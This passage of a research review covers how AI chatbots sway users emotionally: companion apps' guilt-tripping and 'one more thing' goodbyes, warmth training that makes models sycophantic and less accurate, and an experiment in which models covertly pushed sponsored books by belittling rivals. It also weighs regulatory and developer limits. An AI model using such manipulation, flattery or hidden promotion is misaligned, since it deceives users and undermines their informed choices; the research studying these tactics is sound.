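The most informative study would give people the same content in a tone that matches their mood, a tone that does not, or a neutral one, and follow them for weeks. None of the studies above does this. The closest is *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, for which Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three GPT-4o exercise coaches that gave the same kind of advice over WhatsApp. One was told not to be empathetic, another used the model's ordinary empathy, and the third looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and responded as health professionals do. Participants switched coaches repeatedly over six weeks.

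Average step counts, intentions and ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly among the coaches. Participants' intention to follow the advice rose about 0.01 points a day faster, on a five-point scale, with the third coach than with the unempathetic one, and their confidence that they could follow it also rose faster. Both results only just reached significance, and Li and colleagues tested many outcomes. They analysed data from only 13 of the 33 people who had started, and each person's experience with one coach may have affected how they responded to the next. No coach used a tone that deliberately clashed with the person's mood, so the study could not show whether any benefit came from reading the mood or from being kind.

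A better experiment would first ask participants how they feel, then offer all of them the same real choice, such as whether to buy a product, with the same facts. It would assign them at random to one of four groups:

- **Matched:** the tone suits the mood the person reported.
- **Mismatched:** the tone suits the mood that a different participant reported.
- **Inferred:** the tone suits the model's own guess about the person's mood.
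- **Neutral:** the tone is plain.

If the matched and mismatched groups bought more than the neutral group by the same amount, an emotional tone would add influence but reading the mood would not. If the matched group bought more than both other groups, matching the tone to the mood would add influence. Any gap between the matched and inferred groups would show how much influence the model lost by misreading people. Repeating the measurements after a month would show whether the effect lasted, and recording each person's loneliness and distress at the start would show whether it was larger for lonelier or more distressed people.

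Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of people in the neutral group buy the product and matching raises this to 35%. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If matching raised the share to 40%, about 350 per group would be enough. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also calls for larger samples, systematic tests of personalisation, and studies that follow people over time in real settings.

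## What a continuing relationship adds

Most of the experiments described so far paired people with a chatbot that was new to them. Outside the laboratory, some people return to the same one for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous year. About 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than apps sold as companions.

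Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app most evenings for six months and now asks it whether to lend her brother a large sum. Its earlier advice was mostly sensible, so she may check this answer less carefully than she would a stranger's. She now asks it about most things and may follow its reply out of habit. She has told it about her savings, her quarrels with her brother and her fear of seeming selfish, which gives it more information it could use to persuade her than any advertiser's profile would. If it has seemed hurt when she ignored it, she may feel that she owes it something. If evenings with the app have replaced evenings with friends, fewer people are left to tell her if the advice is bad.

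Not all of this requires an emotional bond. Drivers follow a satnav out of trust and habit without being fond of it. Time could also weaken the app's influence, because after six months she has seen its mistakes and recognises the phrases it repeats.

### When users say goodbye

A sense of obligation should be easiest to see when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues studied that moment in research summarised in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). They found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before leaving. They then tested six popular apps, holding 200 new conversations on each. In each conversation, they exchanged four pairs of messages and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

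On five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Including Flourish lowers the often-quoted 37% to 31% of all 1,200 replies.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer (20%), hinted at something they would miss (16%), described holding them back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic. A few of these are milder than the word "manipulation" suggests, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" just to be polite, but a chatbot that claims to exist only for the user is more clearly manipulative.

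The apps replied like this after four exchanges, so the tactics did not depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show whether the companies wanted such replies or the models learned them in training.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in May and June 2025. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot based on GPT-4, and were then told to send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, five manipulative and one neutral. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of both. All five manipulative replies significantly increased the time people spent chatting and the number of messages they sent.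 In the last column, asterisks mark significant differences from the neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74* |
| Presses for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60* |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
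| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70* |

De Freitas and his colleagues report that manipulative farewells raised engagement, measured in messages sent, by up to 14 times. People who read that the chatbot, Jessie, had one more thing to say sent about 3.4 more messages than people who got a neutral goodbye, who averaged 0.23. They also stayed 82 seconds longer. If the hint worked equally well every evening for a year, which is doubtful, it would add about eight hours.

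Staying for another minute is a weak sign of influence. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the replies may not have held back anyone who wanted to go. However, when the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, they found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. The hint also withheld information, and it is natural to ask what the "one more thing" was. The researchers did not test whether anyone changed a belief or spent money.

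Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained some of the extra time and messages after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This suggests that people wrote back briefly to object, as research on reactance would predict. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. These explanations are correlational because the researchers randomly assigned the replies, not the feelings.

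De Freitas and his colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, since people usually feel it towards someone they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to a chatbot. But 43% of the conversations the researchers read included a polite reply, and one participant told the chatbot "You take care of yourself too". In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Curiosity therefore seems to work without a relationship. Guilt may depend on one, but the experiments were too short to show how strongly it would hold someone who had used an app for a year.

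Noticing the tactic gives some protection. Harvard VPAL reports that perceiving manipulative intent weakened the effect of curiosity. But the hint, which kept people longest, was also among the replies they minded least. People who read a reply in which the chatbot said it needed the user, or described grabbing their arm, were much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no significant effect on any of these. The app was imaginary, and real users might be more forgiving. Still, a company that tracked both usage and complaints would have a commercial reason to drop the needy and forceful replies and keep the hints.

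### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Few trials have followed people for weeks. One was part of a 2025 study of emotional ChatGPT use by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers surveyed roughly 4,000 users, analysed conversations with the voice version, and randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of the chatbot for 28 days, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that, in this study, heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more emotional reliance and loneliness, while other patterns of use suggested short-term relief or companionship. This does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the version of the chatbot but not the amount of use, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

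Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's side of the relationship more closely. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and confided in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats.

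The warm versions produced stronger signs of attachment than the cold ones. On 100-point scales, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also scored 3 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, and 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A moderately warm version had the largest effects, while the warmest put some people off. The warmth of the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway between that of the unmodified Llama and the most effective level.

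People enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on. In the first session, participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth only 4 points more. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addictions in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may partly have been a reaction to the study ending.

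At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In a parallel study where people had only one conversation, the odds of choosing this were half as high, which implies about 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Overall, the share of people who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions of the model.

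Four weeks with a warm version did not detectably change people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Participants clearly noticed when the model had access to earlier chats, but this had little effect on their attachment. This may be because the warm versions seemed personalised even to people whose model had no such access.

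The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed personal matters relied on the model about 9 points more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap could be because advice about a quarrel is easier to act on than a conversation about tax policy, but that doesn't explain why it widened. The people who discussed personal matters gained no wellbeing from the extra reliance, and after the month their emotional health was very slightly worse than that of people who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

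The trial's schedule was demanding compared with ordinary use. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular companion users in which only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. But the trial could not reproduce a relationship that someone had chosen and kept up for years.

### Warm and flattering models

A company that wants users to feel close to its chatbot may train it to be warm, and this can change what the chatbot tells them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and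 warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when they stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when they stated a false belief and also expressed emotion. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the extra errors, which is higher than the average on plain questions.

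Warmth itself seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models to give cold, direct replies instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length only narrowed the gap to 7.0 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem.

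Ibrahim and colleagues scored the models' answers but did not test whether people believed those answers. Many of the relevant errors confirm what the user already thinks, so warmth may do more to preserve people's beliefs than to change them. An experiment that measured only movement towards a persuader's position would show no effect. The problem may be larger or smaller in newer models, especially if their developers train for accuracy and warmth together.

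Flattery has a similar effect. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* that found language models are 49% more likely than humans to affirm the views of someone who asks for advice. After getting relationship advice from a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred the flattering models to more candid ones, even when the advice was bad.

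This preference could lead to dependence if people keep going back to the chatbot that agrees with them. Someone who refuses to apologise to a friend may also lose a person they could ask for a second opinion. But people can enjoy being told they are right without depending on the chatbot or being attached to it.

### The dispute over attachment

In the case for limits described earlier, De Freitas assumes that users' bonds with companion apps meet all four usual criteria for attachment. HBS AI Institute describes two of the studies he cites. In one, 14 Replika users had made the app part of their routines at lunch or before bed. In the other, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

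Other psychologists think this evidence is too weak. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots for the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports. They concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They argue that researchers often confuse attachment with simpler things, such as enjoying a chatbot's company or feeling that someone is there. In one of the studies, 90% of students who used Replika said they were lonely, and 90% felt moderate or high social support from it. That shows they found it comforting, but not that they had formed an attachment.

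Heavy use counts as addiction only when it comes with signs such as losing control over the habit, neglecting other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research that found addictive patterns affecting some users' daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design is partly to blame. Even if that is right about those users, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

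Part of the disagreement is about what counts as proof. A strict test would require one person's bond with a chatbot to meet all four criteria, but De Freitas's two examples come from different groups of users. Impram and colleagues found no proof of attachment in 12 studies, which is not evidence that attachment never happens. They also lost the records of their original literature search, had to reconstruct it, and describe the resulting set of studies as incomplete.

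Poor measurement makes the dispute harder to settle. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 studies of problematic AI use and often found a gap between what researchers said they were studying and what they measured. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that some questionnaires may mix emotional with practical dependence. Someone who can't write a report without ChatGPT might get the same score as someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. Another review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026), rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of 22 empirical papers and moderate in the other six.

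The best evidence that some users bond deeply with an AI companion is their grief when it changes, since people rarely grieve for a tool. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches led to grief. It also describes a study of a large online forum where users wrote of pain, helplessness and "losing a lifeline" after companions were wiped. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion gets a new personality. These reactions may be uncommon, because people who volunteer for interviews or post on a forum may be more attached than most users.

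A chatbot could influence someone even if the sceptics are right about attachment. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Habit and trust may be enough to make someone follow advice without checking it, but they give less reason to expect guilt trips to work, since those depend on users caring about the chatbot's supposed feelings.

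### Does attachment make people easier to persuade about other things?

Staying for another minute is a decision about the relationship itself. It would be more serious if attachment to the app made the woman in the earlier example more willing to accept its advice about her brother's loan. None of the studies described here shows this effect.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing what a continuing relationship adds, because it randomly varied how warm the chatbot was over a month. Many participants spent that month discussing politics, but the main results do not include whether the warm versions changed more of their political opinions. The small rise in reliance suggests that a relationship might make people more willing to take advice. But participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so they seem to have separated their fondness for the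 model from their judgement of its usefulness.

One belief did change after a month with a warm version: people were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems in general, not just their own chatbot, really are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. But the warm versions had expressed feelings and claimed experiences, so participants may have treated what they read as evidence about AI, which could have changed their belief without any attachment. AI consciousness was also a subject related to the relationship.

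A direct test would start with the same month of warm or cold conversations. Everyone would then read identical advice on a new subject, such as which pension fund to choose, half from the chatbot they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If the familiar chatbot's extra influence was greater among people who had used the warm version, the bond would be the likely reason. If it was the same in the warm and cold groups, habit or trust would be a better explanation. The result would also help show whether repeated conversations make people more receptive, which the earlier estimate of how repeated effects build up had to leave open.

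## Limits on what a model may say

Regulators and developers can limit what a model says in four main ways. They can ban named tactics such as guilt trips and false deadlines, require accurate claims, forbid hidden aims, or allow the model to evoke only emotions that fit the facts. Each limit's value depends on how much influence it removes, how easily a persuader could regain that influence by other means, and whether anyone can check compliance. A limit can also do harm if it stops a model from giving honest warnings or comfort.

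Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late at night that she has found a lump in her breast. She is terrified and plans to do nothing until she returns from a holiday in three weeks. The chatbot says that her fear is understandable, that most breast lumps are not cancer but some are, that she can only find out by having it examined, and that cancer is usually easier to treat when doctors find it early. It urges her to ring her doctor in the morning and offers to help her write down what to say. A good limit should allow this reply, even though it mentions a frightening possibility, tells her to hurry and tries to change her decision.

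### An experiment with sponsored books

An experiment on shopping bears on several of these limits at once. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They compared five versions of the shop:

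- **Search:** an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its standard description.
- **Persuasive chat:** a chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled chat:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
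- **Quiet chat:** a chatbot that pushed sponsored books secretly, with extra instructions to avoid raising suspicion.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The results did not differ significantly between models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

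| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Labelled chat | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Quiet chat | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot.

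The warning and label together lowered that share by only 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. Disclosure may help somewhat, but more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book. The labelled and quiet versions ran about two weeks after the other three, so comparing them with the persuasive version assumes the two sets of participants were alike.

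Both the ordinary persuasive version of the chatbot and the quiet version hid their aim, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding it. The ordinary version's instructions forbade any mention of sponsorship and told the model "Do not be afraid to be explicit". The quiet version's instructions told it to be subtle and to write descriptions of similar length for every book. The fall from 61.2% to 40.7% with the quiet version therefore reflects a more restrained style of promotion.

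Salvi and colleagues also studied how the models promoted books. The persuasive version rarely made demonstrably false claims, which were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. It relied more on treating the books unequally, with caveats and discouraging remarks 55 points more common for the other books and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more common. In the quiet version, these gaps were 38 and 8 points.

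People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had discouraged them from choosing the other books or barely described those books. They were also more likely to choose one when the model told them why it suited them personally. Superlatives and emotional language were not associated with people's choices, but the models used them for almost every sponsored book. With so little variation, the experiment can't show how much the emotional language influenced people. The models also chose when to use each technique, so these associations may partly reflect differences between users.

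The harm to participants was probably small. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites, and the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as the others. When offered a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. In each of the three persuasive versions, that share fell by about 5 percentage points after participants learned about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, but most people preferred the dollar, so they can't have cared very much which book they got. People might resist more when choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

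### Banning named tactics

A ban on guilt trips, false urgency and exaggerated fear would probably reduce a model's influence only slightly. In DeepMind's policy studies, instructions to use such tactics more than tripled the cue rate but barely changed how many people the model persuaded. A ban could still stop a model from wronging people, which is enough to justify it on the process view. Describing the ban as protection against persuasion would be misleading.

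The effect of banning a list of tactics depends on which ones it includes. Hints that a companion app had one more thing to say kept people chatting longer than needy or forceful goodbyes did, but they seem harmless enough that a list might omit them. OpenAI has tried to reduce similar phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update cut back on "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The notes describe this as an improvement in tone and don't report whether users spent less time chatting.

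Limits could also cover flattery. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' release notes. The update covered the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

A persuader barred from one tactic can use another. None of the eight tactics DeepMind counted covers a dull description of a rival product. A longer list could include it, but models sometimes have good reason to discourage people from one option or say little about it. A rule against caveats, for example, would stop a chatbot from telling a parent that a novel is too violent for a ten-year-old.

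An auditor can easily check some tactics, such as a claim that an offer ends at midnight. Guilt and exaggerated fear require more judgement, and raters in the earlier chatbot studies often disagreed about what counted as a tactic. Salvi and colleagues had more success using narrow definitions and comparing claims against the catalogue. Agreement between their two human raters averaged 0.87, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest, at 0.67, for flat descriptions, which are among the techniques most closely associated with influence, so some of the tactics that matter most may also be the hardest to check.

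A well-written ban would allow the reply about the lump, because the danger and the reason to hurry are both real. A crude filter could still flag it for combining the word "cancer" with advice not to wait. A model trained to avoid such flags might instead tell the woman to consider seeing a professional at some point. That reply would be worse, since fear appeals work best for a single act such as making an appointment, especially when they include a coping statement.

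### Requiring accuracy

An accuracy rule removes the influence that comes from false claims. It matters especially for the most persuasive models, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that those models became less accurate when instructed to pack in facts. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so an accuracy rule might not make it much less persuasive. The rule could reduce persuasiveness more if checking every claim forced a model to make fewer of them.

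A truthfulness rule should restrict a persuader most when their claim is false, as it did when GPT-4o had to promote conspiracy theories using only true statements. Sellers rarely face that problem, because they can usually say something true and attractive about a book, a supplement or a pension fund, and something true and discouraging about each rival.

A rule against demonstrable falsehoods would therefore have allowed most of the bookselling chatbot's methods. A stricter rule, requiring the model to be able to support every factual claim, would have excluded more of them. The persuasive version of the chatbot made plausible claims about books' reception or cultural importance that couldn't be verified from the catalogue, and these were 43 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The stricter rule still wouldn't prevent the model from misleading people with true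 statements.

To prevent that, a rule would have to cover the overall impression a reply gives. An auditor could check this by repeating the same request and changing only which product has a sponsor. If the model calls a thriller "a gripping read that suits you perfectly" when the publisher pays and "a thriller" when it doesn't, the payment has changed the advice, even if both descriptions are true. The auditor would need access to the company's system and would have to run many such pairs, because a model's answers vary even when the sponsor stays the same.

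A simpler rule could require a model to describe competing options at similar length. Salvi and colleagues' analysis gives this some support, since differences in description length statistically accounted for about 11 points of the 20-point gap between the persuasive and quiet versions. But the quiet version still influenced people considerably, so equal length alone would not make advice impartial.

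An accuracy rule would bar a chatbot from promising the woman with the lump that it is nothing, and from saying that the chatbot has been worried about her if it has no such feelings. The chatbot could still truthfully reassure her that most breast lumps are not cancer. Because the risk rises with age, that reassurance should be more cautious if she is 75 than if she is 25. But listing every exception could bury the advice to ring her doctor, so the rule should let a model leave out details that would not change what the person ought to do.

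### Disclosing hidden aims or removing them

A rule against hidden aims could require a chatbot to disclose that it is promoting something, or it could forbid the promotion. The book experiment suggests that forbidding it would have a much larger effect. Persuasion added 34 points over the neutral chatbot, which had no instructions to persuade. Disclosure removed about 6 of those points on average.

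Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't realise that it also explained the chatbot's enthusiasm. The low detection score for the labelled version fits this explanation, although some participants may have seen the labels and not thought of sponsorship as bias. When sponsorship was disclosed, the models sometimes presented it as a sign of quality, so a persuader can use the disclosure itself to help sell the product.

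A fuller disclosure might work better, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, where people learned the chatbot's position and methods. A bookshop could tell customers that its chatbot will praise the books publishers pay for and play down the rest. Customers might find this more useful than the word "Sponsored", but companies would be reluctant to write it. The disclosure should appear before the conversation because of the sleeper effect.

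A disclosure rule could also miss aims that have no outside sponsor, as when a companion app promotes itself by trying to keep users talking. The rule would need to cover a company's own products, including the chatbot subscription, and its interest in how long people use the chatbot.

Users can't be relied on to catch violations. Fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits, limits on persuasive techniques, and a separation between recommending products and promoting them. Auditors would have to read the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and the company's contracts with advertisers. They could still miss an aim that came from how the company trained the model.

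This separation would also be best for the woman with the lump. Suppose a private clinic pays the chatbot's owner for each patient, and the warning ends with a link to that clinic. A label might make her suspect that the chatbot is exaggerating the danger to win a customer, and she might ignore good advice. Without a label, her fear might send her to an expensive clinic she doesn't need. She has less reason to doubt the warning if the chatbot gives it with no commercial instructions and a separate page lists local doctors, including free ones. Neither version of the rule would affect an unsponsored warning.

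### Requiring emotions to fit the facts

The fitting-emotion standard allows a model to evoke only warranted and proportionate emotions, and requires its advice to match. This would rule out influence that depends on exaggerated danger, undeserved guilt or false reassurance. A model could still influence people with accurate information, even when that information reasonably frightens them.

A persuader could still choose which fitting emotions to evoke. Many people reasonably fear poverty in old age, and a pension can reduce the danger. A chatbot could describe that poverty vividly, recommend the one fund that pays it a commission, and never mention a cheaper fund that would do the same job. Each emotion might fit its object even though the advice as a whole served the seller. The standard therefore needs an added rule against hidden aims or a requirement to describe alternatives fairly.

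Compliance with this limit is harder to check than with the others, because raters have to agree on how much fear a situation deserves. Auditors could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing replies to different cases. A warning should become stronger as the symptoms become more dangerous, but not when the user mentions having money or a sponsor starts paying. These tests would expose a model whose warnings depended on something other than the danger, though they would not establish the right level of fear.

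No experiment described so far has tested whether such a rule reduces a model's influence. The rule's main advantage over a list of forbidden emotions is that it better preserves honest speech. It permits the reply about the lump because the possibility of cancer justifies concern and an examination is the right response.

The standard also applies to tone. The woman is already terrified, so the chatbot has no reason to describe what untreated cancer does to people. It should make the danger seem manageable without denying it. If another user reported the same lump and shrugged it off, a more alarming reply could be appropriate. But a model can misjudge how frightened someone is. A developer worried about complaints might also make every reply mild, and the user who shrugged off the lump would then not get the stronger warning.

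### Developers' written rules

The largest developers have published rules that combine several of these limits. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, calls the Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". That version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty covers what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and that supporting agency means helping people better understand, choose and act for themselves.

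These values suggest a duty of accuracy and a rule against weakening people's reasoning, but they are less specific about which sentences a model may write. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. One hard case would be a reply that is frightening, accurate and commercially useful.

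The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more explicit about manipulation. Its commitments, which apply wherever OpenAI's models are used, include not allowing the models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The wording leaves unclear whether manipulation has to be targeted or large-scale to count, so it might not cover a salesman's chatbot that manipulates one lonely customer.

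How far a rule binds depends on who can override it. The 2025 Spec ranks instructions in five levels:

1. **Root** rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System** rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. **Developer** instructions, from companies that build products on the model.
4. **User** instructions, from the person in the conversation.
5. **Guidelines**, which the context alone can override.

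A company that built a companion app on the model could override a guideline against guilt trips, but not a root-level ban on them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". According to the release notes, it discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified which kinds of relationship a model may have with teenagers.

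In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI also promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages other developers to do the same. The woman with the lump would therefore have a stronger written assurance of a proper warning in ChatGPT than in another company's app built on the same model.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to the fitting-emotion standard. It allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Under its test for hidden influence, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not direct it to manipulate their users against those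 users' interests, for example with false urgency.

Google has a different kind of rule, based on what a model can do. King explains that the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most capable models, now includes an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models whose abilities someone could misuse "to systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold therefore doesn't specify which appeals a model should avoid in an ordinary conversation. A polite, highly persuasive model could cross it even if one that often used clumsy guilt trips did not.

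Written rules also need enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it, and *SpecEval* (2025) treats measuring how well models follow such documents as a research problem. In the book experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all secretly promoted sponsored books when told to. This is weak evidence that their rules fail in practice, because the instructions said that participants had consented to deception and would learn the truth afterwards. But a real shop could falsely claim the same in its system prompt, and the model would have little means of checking.

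### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a limit on manipulation into law. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. One ban concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. As adopted in 2024, it applies when all of the following are true:

1. An AI system uses such a technique.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
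3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has a similar harm requirement but applies even without a manipulative technique. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

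The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to decide for themselves. The Act's preamble adds that harm can accumulate over time and that a company need not have intended it. It also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

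Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Because of this focus on outcomes, the law is narrower than most of the limits on speech discussed above. Recommending the secretly sponsored book would probably fall outside Article 5, because choosing one popular novel over another does no significant harm, though other consumer laws may require disclosure. The reply about the lump should also fall outside it, since the reply helps the woman decide and makes harm less likely.

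The supplement advertisement from the beginning is a stronger candidate. It exaggerates a danger and sets a deadline, and someone who trusted the supplement might put off real treatment. If the buyer lost only the price of a bottle, the case would be much weaker. A companion app's plea to stay for another minute would be too trivial on its own. A year of such pleas that cut someone off from their friends might count, but a regulator would have to show that the pleas, and not the person's existing loneliness, caused the isolation.

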